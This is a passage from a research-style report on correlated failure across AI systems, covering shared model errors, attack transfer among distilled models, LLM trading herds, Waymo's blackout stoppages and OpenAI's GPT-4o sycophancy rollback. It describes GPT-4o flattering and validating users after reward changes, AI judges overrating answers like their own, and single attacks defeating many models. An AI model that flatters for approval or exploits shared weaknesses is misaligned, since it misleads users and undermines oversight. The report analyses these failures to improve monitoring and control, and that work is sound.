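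In the programming study, it made almost no difference whether the prompt was a plain request, a request to reason step by step or a request for an unconventional solution. Operators' instructions can differ much more than these prompts did, for example by forbidding refunds or requiring approval for payments, so they may matter more than the study suggests.

The effect of tools and private data is largely unmeasured. Ron and colleagues varied the harness, the software that lets a model run commands and edit files. Among programs that failed at least once, 65% of pairs built with the same harness failed on identical inputs, compared with 55% of pairs built with different ones. But the harnesses mostly ran different models, and the researchers ran each combination only once, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the harness from that of the model. None of these studies gave copies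 of one model different tools or documents and counted their joint failures, the measurement that an operator of a large fleet would need most. Tools can also add to the correlation. Ghanem lists shared harnesses, instructions and search sources among the ways one flaw can reach several systems.

### What different models add

Models are also used without voting, often by many organisations that make separate decisions about the same people and each choose their own model. Economists and computer scientists call the dangers of everyone choosing the same model "algorithmic monoculture", a problem that Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised in 2021. Cohen and colleagues summarise the result as follows: a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

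Suppose a tool wrongly rejects a good applicant 10% of the time, while a human assessor does so 15% of the time. Each of two employers would prefer the tool. If both use it, both will reject the applicant 10% of the time. If they used two independent human assessors instead, both would reject her only about 2% of the time.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs and job descriptions. Each of up to 20 employers used a language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If all 20 used the same ranking, 75% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer picked a model at random from the 20 available, about 20% still got none. With random rankings, the figure would be 0.3%. Twenty employers choosing models this way thus excluded about as many applicants as five or six employers ranking applicants at random. Some of the 20% may have been unsuited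 to the job and would have been rejected by any competent employer, so this overlap may not all be error.

A model's vendor is a poor guide to how much it differs from other models. Ghanem points out that models from separate vendors often learn from the same public text and code, and that verification standards that require only a different team or supplier can miss this. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better predictor. They measured how much the writing of 38 models differed in answers to 100 open-ended prompts, then checked whether those differences predicted shared errors on ten unrelated sets of test questions.

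Tieman and Markou use file compression to measure the distance between two answers. If the answers take up 1,000 bytes each when compressed separately and 1,100 when compressed together, the second adds little new information, and the distance is 0.1. If they take up 1,900 bytes together, the distance is 0.9. They also compressed shuffled versions of the answers to remove the part of the distance that comes only from using different characters.

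For errors, they took the cases in which at least one of two models was wrong and measured how often both gave the same wrong answer. Their baseline is stricter than a random choice among the options. They used the other 36 models to estimate how likely each wrong answer was to be chosen, then measured whether the pair agreed more often than those estimates predicted. On the resulting scale, where 0 is chance, pairs with the most similar writing scored 0.167 and pairs with the most different writing scored 0.086. Differences in the meaning of the answers, a more common measure of diversity, predicted almost nothing on their own.

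An operator could use differences in writing to choose models that share fewer errors, but the gain would be modest. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy and meaning, the rank correlation between distance in writing and shared error was −0.216, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation. Even the most different pairs shared more errors than expected by chance. The models had no tools and no harness, so the result may not apply to agents.

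Operators also use one model to check another. Ghanem proposes dividing the rate at which the checker misses the first model's flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws from an independent source. Suppose the first model introduces a flaw in 10% of tasks and the checker misses 10% of independent flaws. If the two models fail independently, the ratio is 1 and 1% of tasks end up with an undetected flaw. If the checker misses 40% of the first model's flaws, the ratio is 4 and 4% of tasks do. Some evidence suggests ratios above 1. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answer. Checks that do not rely on a language model, such as a program that tests code against fixed rules, avoid this problem for the flaws they are designed to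 find.

### Shared vulnerability to attack

The overlap in models' failures on ordinary questions may not predict how many models one attack would affect, because an attacker looks for inputs that make models fail. Attacks can transfer from one model to another and can pass between agents, as in the simulation that Hammond and colleagues report.

*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) scores a group of models by the smallest number of inputs that together defeat a chosen share of the group, divided by the number of models in it. If the target is 17 models out of 20, the score is 1/20, or 0.05, when a single input defeats all 17, and 17/20, or 0.85, when every model needs its own input. The same success rate against single models is compatible with either score. Operators need to know the difference because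 it determines how much of a fleet is still undefeated after the first successful attack.

They first tested the measure on small programs that recognise handwritten digits. Defeating a group with varied designs and training took more separate attacks than defeating a group that differed only in its random starting values. They then trained 20 varied programs on the outputs of one larger "teacher", a process called distillation. The number of attacks needed to defeat 85% of the group fell substantially, but the success rate of attacks on individual programs did not reflect this change.

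Developers often distil language models too, because a small model can acquire some of a large model's skills cheaply. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report that groups of language models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and from a Claude Opus model scored lower than the models they started from. This is evidence that distillation can give models from different developers the same weakness.

The evidence is limited because the researchers assume an attacker with full access to the models' internals, which attackers of commercial models usually lack. They also fix each model's output so that it does not vary by chance. Their search for the smallest set of attacks is approximate and may miss an attack that works on more models, so a lower score could partly mean that broad attacks were easier to find in that group. When exact copies receive the same input and have fixed output, one successful attack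 works on all of them by definition. It is not yet known how much operators' different instructions and tools raise the number of attacks needed against a real fleet.

### Language models as traders

Shared errors can do more damage when each system changes the conditions for the others, as in the two market crises. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, using language models that trade a single imaginary asset. They first asked seven models how they would trade in 64 situations. They worked out how strongly each model responded to the gap between the asset's price and its true value, set that part of its behaviour aside, and measured how correlated the rest was between models.

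The correlation was higher between models that scored better on general tests unrelated to trading. Averaging the decisions of many models could not reduce the variance of this remaining behaviour below about half that of a single model. By the formula for the effective number of independent copies, the average decision of a large number of such traders would vary about as much as that of two independent ones.

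Ross and colleagues found no significant effect of sharing a provider and concluded that using more providers would not address the main cause, but their data are too limited to support that conclusion. Seven models form only 21 pairs, and only about three of these could have shared a provider, so the study could easily have missed an effect. Kim and colleagues, who studied 349 models, did find one. The 21 pairs also overlap, because each model appears in six of them, which makes the link with capability less certain than the reported significance suggests. Ross and colleagues also averaged five answers from each model before comparing models, which removes much of the random variation that separate trading agents would show.

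In the next experiment, copies of one model traded alongside programs that bought and sold at random. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. The tracking error, the average distance between price and true value, fell steadily as the language models' share of the market rose. With only language models trading, the error was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model. The models received a fairly accurate signal of the asset's value and acted on it together, and their similarity made the price more accurate.

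The researchers then gave every trader the same eight comments in each round. Under neutral comments, the models still kept the price closer to the true value than random traders did. In the misleading version, all eight comments said that the value signal was 25–30% too high and told the traders to use a lower figure. When all the traders were language models, the tracking error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, whereas all three models had always done so under neutral comments.

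This experiment is good evidence that models which improve a market on average can make it much worse when they all accept the same falsehood. It doesn't show how likely that is, because the experimenters built the correlation in by giving every trader the same false comments and no contrary source. Real traders read different news, hold different positions and can learn from losses. The study had no human traders for comparison, and people who received the same comments might have made the same mistake. Each market contained only one family of models, so the experiment cannot show whether a mixture would have resisted the falsehood better.

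Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, used language models to repeat classic experiments on herding, in which each trader sees some private information and what others have done. The models relied mainly on their private information and made more rational decisions than the human participants. This is consistent with the trading simulation. Traders who ignore the crowd are less likely to amplify each other's mistakes through prices, but they can still fail together if they all receive the same false report.

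### Two kinds of investor in a fund

*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, an article for the European Central Bank by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compares language models with a simpler kind of AI. Both played investors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a fund. Withdrawing pays a small, certain amount, while staying can pay more but pays nothing if the fund defaults. The decision depends partly on what the other investors do.

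The simpler investors used Q-learning, which learns by trial and error, keeping a running estimate of each choice's value. They all withdrew, even when the fund was sound. Each default during training lowered the estimated value of staying, and an investor that rarely stays gathers little evidence to correct a low estimate. The same method in the same environment led all of them to the same harmful choice without their needing to copy each other.

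The language models never withdrew when the fund was strong. When its condition was middling, identical copies with identical instructions made different choices because they formed different expectations about one another. Economic theory gives no single answer in that case, since the sensible choice is to do what the others do.

Copies of a model can therefore disagree even when they have the same prompts and data, at least when nothing in the prompt favours one of several reasonable answers. Such disagreement offers little protection against an exploit, which works by pushing the model firmly towards one answer. When the researchers also gave each copy its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund, the copies' choices became more alike, because the information favoured one expectation. Private data therefore does not always make copies more independent.

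The experiment is a stylised game, and its results may depend on the models and payoffs, but it shows that the training method can matter as much as the number of copies. The language models never ran on a sound fund and the Q-learners ran every time, so a regulator who had tested only one type would have been wrong about the other.

### Whether people adopt the models' errors

If people rely on similar models for advice, the models' shared errors could spread to decisions that no AI system makes directly. Spiro (2026) tested this with forecasts in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of "yes" on 568 questions with known outcomes from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. At that level, averaging three models reduces error only as much as averaging about 1.2 independent ones.

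However, the measure exaggerates how much the models have in common. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If one forecaster always says 50% and another always says 60%, their errors are perfectly correlated because only the outcome varies between questions, even if they share no bias about particular subjects. The figure still shows that averaging the three models will not cancel most of their error.

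Spiro then looked for signs that people had absorbed these errors. He took 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and compared the Metaculus community's forecasts before and after. The forecasts moved towards the answers the models later gave, but they also moved towards the true outcomes, as forecasts should when more information arrives. After Spiro adjusted for this, the models had no significant effect.

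The result is weak evidence that people resist the models' errors. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it could easily have missed a real one. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models and had little reason to defer to them, unlike many people who ask a chatbot about money or health. The later forecasts were the first recorded after 1 February 2023, so for many questions they may capture only the first few months after ChatGPT's release, before most people had started using such models.

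## Waymo's fleet in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. At one point, 130,000 customers had no power (Fortune, 2025). Hundreds of Waymo's driverless taxis were driving in the affected area, and many of them stopped in the road to wait for advice from the company's staff. The common cause was the loss of the traffic signals, not an attack or a software exploit, and it triggered the same cautious rule throughout the fleet.

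### Stop, and ask if unsure

All of Waymo's vehicles use the same driving system. It treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's first full account of the day, explains that a vehicle may also request a "confirmation check" from a person. Waymo's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses the passenger service, adds that the vehicle waits for remote staff to respond, which they usually do promptly (Waymo, 2026).

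The check is a per-instance limit on what a vehicle may do when it is uncertain. It is a sound rule for one vehicle, because a short wait does little harm and a wrong decision at a junction can kill someone. But it relies on remote staff shared by the whole fleet, much as sellers in the Flash Crash relied on the market's liquidity. Waymo introduced the checks early in its deployment and found that they worked in smaller outages.

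Waymo told city supervisors in March 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports this as the number Waymo employed for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles, while CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports it as the number available at any time. If all 70 were on duty, each would cover about 43 vehicles. That can be enough on an ordinary day, when requests come at scattered times.

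### The requests arrive together

Some traffic signals were dark by noon, and for several hours the vehicles handled them without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the vehicles' confirmation requests rose far above their usual volume. Staff took longer to answer, and some vehicles remained stopped at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They logged 1,593 "stoppage events", which the CPUC defines as stops of at least 120 seconds in which a vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. That is an average of almost two stops per vehicle, although KQED and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority both treat 1,593 as a number of vehicles. Together the stops lasted at least 53 hours, and possibly much longer. Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long its vehicles had obstructed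 traffic.

After more than 96% of the stops, the vehicle drove on by itself. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved vehicles 62 times, and that first responders moved two more.

Waymo also reports that its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day. Comparing this figure directly with the 1,593 stops would not give a failure rate, because some stops had other causes, such as congestion or another driver's erratic behaviour, and some successful crossings may have followed a long wait for an answer.

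### What the stopped vehicles blocked

San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, filed *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) with the CPUC on behalf of itself and the city's police, fire and emergency departments. The filing lists 42 separate incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stationary Waymo vehicles blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. The agency believes its records miss many incidents because staff were busy with the emergency.

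The fire department's records contain three cases of emergency crews encountering Waymo vehicles. At about 2:20 p.m., firefighters arriving at the substation had to move a Waymo vehicle so that other crews could get through. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. came across a stopped Waymo vehicle on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo vehicle blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building in Chinatown. A dispatcher phoned Waymo about it at 5:43 p.m. and was still on hold ten minutes later.

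The first case happened well before the surge in requests, so a shortage of remote staff probably does not explain it. The other two fit Waymo's account of the delays better, though the records do not show why those vehicles stopped.

The phone line for first responders was also a shared resource, and it too ran short of capacity. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., and one person spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. There had been a warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the same line five times during another emergency without getting an effective response.

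### A queue for the remote staff

A simple calculation shows how quickly such a team can fall behind. The numbers are illustrative, since Waymo has not published how many requests it received or how long each took to answer. Suppose 20 assistants each need two minutes per request, so together they can answer 600 an hour. If they serve 800 vehicles, each of which normally sends a request once every two hours, they receive 400 requests an hour and have time to spare.

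In a power cut, requests from the vehicles triple to 1,200 an hour, while the staff still answer 600. After one hour the backlog is 600 requests, and a vehicle that joins the queue then will wait an hour.

This overstates the queue somewhat, because a waiting vehicle does not reach another dark signal and send a second request. With that correction, about 310 vehicles are waiting after an hour. The queue levels off at 400 stopped vehicles, half the fleet, when the vehicles still moving send requests as fast as the staff can answer them. The table gives the results for other rates.

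| Requests per moving vehicle per hour | Vehicles waiting after one hour | Vehicles waiting once the queue levels off | Wait for an answer by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (normal) | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |
| 1 | 126 | 200 | 20 minutes |
| 1.5 | 311 | 400 | 40 minutes |
| 3 | 570 | 600 | 60 minutes |

A lasting queue forms only when vehicles send more than 0.75 requests an hour each, which is 1.5 times the normal rate. Experience of small outages can therefore mislead an operator. If an outage affects 100 of the 800 vehicles and triples their request rate, total demand rises only to 500 requests an hour and the staff keep up. In this example, they can keep up with at most 200 affected vehicles.

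The harm from one vehicle's request therefore depends on how many other vehicles are sending requests at the same time, as with requests to the human reviewers in the earlier example of risky agent actions. Testing one vehicle at a dark signal would not reveal the problem, because the staff would answer at once.

The law professor Bryant Walker Smith observed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might need to free particular vehicles first. He speculated that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. The calculation, however, assumes that every answer frees a vehicle. If half the answers go to vehicles with no room to move, staff free only 300 vehicles an hour.

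### Stopping a fleet that is already on the road

Stopping a fleet of vehicles is harder than pausing E-mini trading for five seconds, because a vehicle that stops where it is may block the street and cause the harm that stopping is meant to prevent. Waymo therefore had to do more than refuse new bookings. It let riders finish their trips where possible, told vehicles to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

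This took time, and the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. As with the faulty CrowdStrike file, the harm continued after the company had acted on the cause.

Waymo could perhaps have suspended service sooner. It began recalling some vehicles at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power, but an hour later it told the San Francisco Chronicle that it was still serving the city, according to the newspaper's report in Mass Transit (2026). At the March hearing, its representatives said that the utility's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

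City officials also played some part in the suspension. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive at 5:46 p.m. about the blocked fire engine, and later said he had phoned to ask her to take the vehicles off the road immediately. In its filing, Waymo attributes the suspension to conditions on the streets, and the time of the call is not clear from the messages. Mission Local (2025) reported that the public announcement came a little after 7 p.m. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still off.

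### One change for every vehicle

Waymo then changed the driving system across its whole fleet, much as a developer can fix a hosted model for every customer at once. Staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives vehicles there more context when they reach an unlit traffic light. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, as saying that with this information vehicles "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance".

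In the illustrative queue, halving the requests would work as well as doubling the staff from 20 to 40, and it would not leave 20 people with little to do on ordinary days. But reducing requests also removes a human check from many vehicles at the same moment. If the driving system misjudges a certain kind of dark junction, every vehicle in the marked region could now repeat a mistake that staff might previously have caught. Waymo has not published results that would show how large this risk is.

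The company also added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about signals that are not working. The alert counts requests from all vehicles together, but it does not limit anything automatically, and a person still has to decide what to do. Waymo says it also improved its staffing for major incidents, but at the hearing it could not say how many people it had added.

### Waymo's defence and its critics

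Waymo argues that the outage itself and the number of dark traffic signals caused most of the gridlock. Conditions were so severe that the city advised people to stay at home. The company calls the combination of circumstances a novel challenge and points to the 7,000 signals its vehicles crossed. It also says that its vehicles have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in San Francisco.

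The SFMTA acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effects of stranded vehicles from those of the power cut, and that most of the extra emergency calls were unrelated to driverless vehicles. But the ambulance and the fire engine were delayed regardless of how much of the general congestion Waymo caused. The crash statistics do not measure the risk of correlated failure, because a fleet can be safer than human drivers on an average day and still have many vehicles fail together on a rare one.

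William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended the vehicles, arguing that they could have cleared the jams if Waymo had let them proceed without human confirmation. The queue calculation supports his point about the delays. The 7,000 crossings are weaker support for his confidence in the driving system, because the vehicles presumably requested confirmation at the junctions where uncertainty was highest, and their success elsewhere is little evidence of how they would have performed there.

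CBS News reported that mobile service also failed and that vehicles lost contact with the company. In its filing, Waymo instead blamed the volume of requests. If communications did fail in places, extra staff would not have helped the vehicles there.

Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the vehicles. He also wants regulators to demand proof that robotaxi companies can handle an earthquake, according to *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), a Reuters article in Cyprus Mail. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules that guarantee backup remote operations.

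Smith would require more of the vehicle itself. He has argued for a minimum standard for the safe state that an automated vehicle must reach when it cannot continue, so that pausing in a live traffic lane would not count. A vehicle that can always find somewhere safe to stop can wait an hour for an answer from staff without blocking an ambulance, which makes a shortage of staff much less harmful. Finding a safe place would be difficult, though, in a street already full of stationary cars.

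### What regulators asked for in 2026

The CPUC first asked for the facts. At a conference on 9 January, Waymo declined to give the number of stoppages, calling it a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo disclosed the number and told the CPUC that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's current rulemaking.

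San Francisco disagreed and asked the state to require emergency plans from each operator, exercises to test them, and data on the number, length and location of stoppages. It wanted these duties to grow with the size of the fleet, arguing that the risk to the whole system rises with the number of vehicles. Its proposal would regulate operators by fleet size as well as by the behaviour of each vehicle.

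Some new duties for operators were already planned. A 2024 state law gave them until 1 July 2026 to set up a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless vehicles may use public roads, adopted wider regulations on 28 April. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that operators must respond promptly when officials send an electronic message ordering vehicles out of an area. The regulations also set training standards for remote assistants. Better training may improve each answer, but the problem on 20 December was that too many vehicles needed answers at the same time.

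In May, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions. On 14 August, they approved the company's expansion into more of California (CPUC, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the San Francisco outage as evidence that Waymo vehicles could block its buses and trolleys. The staff replied that the DMV was responsible for safe operation on the roads. A CPUC decision proposed in September (Baker, *Track 1A Decision*, 2026) covers permits, exemptions, airports and similar administrative matters, but not outages or remote staffing.

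Waymo vehicles were involved in gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations the following year. Lurie asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). A software change that helps vehicles recognise a power cut may not help them in a holiday crowd, where the traffic signals still work.

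The DMV later restricted the whole fleet over a separate problem. In November it ordered Waymo to stop driving on California's freeways because of an "imminent hazard", after what the company called encounters with construction zones, as KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported. The order covered every Waymo vehicle in the state but only on freeways, so the regulator could remove a shared hazard without halting the whole service.

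## OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback: one fault and one fix for every user

When every copy of a system has the same fault, one repair can fix them all. OpenAI made such a repair in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, a language model in ChatGPT, made the model flatter users. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a notice on OpenAI's community forum, dates that account to 29 April.

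OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. It had begun releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night, to reduce the harm quickly, they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

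Some people may therefore have used the faulty version for about five days. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file much faster, but its customers then spent days repairing machines, whereas ChatGPT's users had nothing to repair.

### How training made the model more agreeable

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI found that, besides complimenting users, GPT-4o validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

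OpenAI shapes its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

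An invented example shows how changes can be harmless one at a time and harmful together. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.7, while users' ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.8. If only the main signal counts, the honest answer leads by 0.1. Each time 10% of the total weight moves to users' ratings, that lead shrinks by 0.04. The honest answer still leads by 0.06 after one change and by 0.02 after two, but after three the flattering answer leads by 0.02 and training starts to favour it.

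### Why the tests passed

Before release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests that could have delayed the launch measured sycophancy. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", though none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

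The A/B test resembled the small first ring that CrowdStrike adopted after its outage. The test didn't stop the update because OpenAI judged such tests partly by users' ratings, and training had just made the model better at earning good ratings. A larger trial with the same measures would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

### Why limits on each user had nothing to catch

A cap on messages or spending does not restrain flattery, because a flattering answer uses no more messages or money than an honest one. Filters that check single replies for dangerous content would also miss most of it. Suppose someone asks whether to leave a job and start a business, and gets a reply that calls the plan brave and encourages them to go ahead. That may be reasonable advice for this person, but if the model gives nearly everyone the same answer, it will also encourage many people with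 poor plans.

Hammond and colleagues describe the general form of this risk, in which minor harmful behaviour can be tolerable in isolation but compound in aggregate, in ways that are not obvious from inspecting one agent. Some GPT-4o conversations looked unacceptable even on their own, however. According to Georgetown Law's brief, the model endorsed harmful statements, and a good filter might have caught some of those responses.

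Suppose the old version endorses a bad plan in 1% of conversations and the new one does so in 1.1%. A person who has ten conversations will not notice the difference, but the increase adds 100,000 endorsements across 100 million conversations. To detect it with confidence, an analyst would need to compare roughly 190,000 conversations from each version. A provider of OpenAI's size has that many conversations and almost no customer does, but the provider still has to decide what counts as endorsing a bad plan and measure how often it happens.

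### The argument for central control

A provider that hosts a model handles every request to it, so it can detect patterns that no customer sees. It also controls the servers that run the copies, so it can change or stop all of them. If both premises hold, a fault can be corrected sooner when the copies are identical, because one repair fixes them all, whereas five different models might need five repairs. Owners of identical Windows machines could also use the same patch for all of them, but they had to install it on each machine.

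The GPT-4o case supports the last premise well. OpenAI replaced the model for everyone in about a day, and the change to the system prompt took effect even sooner. The case supports the premise about detection less well, since OpenAI handled all the traffic and still released the update to everyone.

### Copies that no one can recall

The provider controls every copy only if it hosts them all. Some developers publish a model's weights, and anyone can then download and run it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the GPT-4o rollback with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI released. People were downloading it from one site more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering the model, but it could not withdraw the copies people already had or monitor how they used them. Users can also switch off any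 safety filter that comes with the model, or retrain it to remove its safeguards.

Hosting sites can take down a dangerous model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for casual users, though determined users can still find copies elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and products built on the old version keep its flaws. Attackers may also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. They can do this on their own computers, where no provider will notice thousands of failed attempts.

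Developers cannot recall an open model, so they have to take more precautions before release. Casper and colleagues recommend staged access, in which developers learn from limited use before they publish the weights, and better ways to remove dangerous material from the training data. For models already in circulation, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for tools to trace where a harmful model came from. Tracing would help investigators find an operator but would not repair the other copies.

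One advantage of downloaded copies is that their developer cannot change them all overnight, so an update like the one to GPT-4o would reach only users who chose to install it.

### Finding a pattern across accounts

Anthropic has given the clearest example of a provider detecting a pattern that no single account would show. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using its Claude models without permission to train their own. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account. A customer sending one request a minute would reach that number in 11 hours, so a per-account cap low enough to stop this would have stopped many ordinary customers too.

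Individual requests often looked harmless. AI News gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The purpose became clear only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. VentureBeat reports that MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, and that Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before the company released the model it was training.

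This is good evidence that a provider can find such patterns, but weaker evidence that it finds them in time. Anthropic could not take back the answers it had already given. New accounts replaced the ones it banned, according to The Tech Outlook's *DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax accused of extracting Claude’s capabilities*. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed their requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, and it could count only the campaigns it had found.

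The GPT-4o case also shows that people outside the company can notice a pattern. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI withdrew the update after users complained about it, and Casper and colleagues credit external evaluation with identifying the problem. OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals it was monitoring. Users could recognise flattery without being able to search all the conversations, even though it had registered as success on OpenAI's measures.

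Monitoring of AI systems after release is still immature. The US standards agency NIST published a study of it in March 2026 and, according to ExecutiveGov, considers the field fragmented. NIST (2026) lists basic questions that are still open, including how often to monitor and how to combine automated checks with human ones.

### What a rollback leaves in place

OpenAI could roll back because the fault had arrived with an update and the company still had the previous version. If an exploit works on every version a provider has released, there is no safe version to restore, so engineers must first develop a fix. A rollback also removes whatever was good in the update, and OpenAI's users lost its other improvements along with the flattery.

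Some copies may not follow the default version. Businesses that build products on a hosted model often pin it, which means they keep using a fixed, dated version so that their product does not change without warning. Pinning would protect them from a bad update, which CrowdStrike's customers had no such protection against on 19 July 2024. But pinning also preserves any fault in the old version. If 30% of requests go to pinned versions with a fault, repairing the default model leaves those requests exposed until the customers switch. The provider can force the switch by retiring the old versions, but doing so may break some customers' products.

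A rollback also does not undo what has already happened. If someone quit a job on ChatGPT's advice, restoring the earlier model did not get the job back. With agents, the damage can accumulate faster. If a fleet of agents makes 1,000 wrong payments an hour and a rollback takes 24 hours to reach all of them, up to 24,000 more wrong payments could go out after the provider decides to roll back.

The provider can limit this damage by stopping the model altogether, but many people depend on it. OpenAI could serve an older version instead. Without one, it would have had to leave the fault in place or cut off 500 million weekly users. The prospect of such a large outage may make a provider wait for stronger evidence, which lengthens the correction lag. A provider would have less reason to wait if it could stop only some of what the model does, for example by blocking payments across all its customers'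 agents while they went on answering questions. California could similarly take Waymo's vehicles off freeways without stopping the taxi service.

### What providers do across accounts

Providers' published limits still mostly apply to one customer at a time. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of providers' controls, finds that OpenAI and Anthropic both set rate limits for each organisation. OpenAI has six such limits for each model, covering requests, tokens, images and audio, and rejects requests once a customer exceeds any of them. Anthropic lets an organisation make up to 300 requests a minute to create agents through its managed service.

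Anthropic says it looks for coordinated misuse using classifiers and "behavioural fingerprinting", which looks for characteristic patterns in requests. These tools can reveal that thousands of accounts are linked. They are less suited to detecting a fault like GPT-4o's, where the affected accounts have only the model in common.

After the rollback, OpenAI mostly promised changes to what it does before a launch. It said it would test for sycophancy, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, and give more weight to its testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even subtle changes. The programmer Simon Willison, who had found the company's first account of the incident thin, compared the second to a good report on a service outage (Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*). The sycophancy tests address the fault that OpenAI missed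 in April 2025. Testers' impressions may matter more for catching the next fault, because testers can notice a problem that nobody anticipated.

### Proposals to limit a whole fleet of agents

Researchers have proposed limits that apply to many agents as a group. The most extensive design, in *Distributional AGI Safety* by Tomašev, Franklin and three colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), would have agents trade services inside a controlled market whose operator checks everything that enters or leaves. It builds on the "sandbox economy" in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which distinguishes such markets by how permeable their boundaries are.

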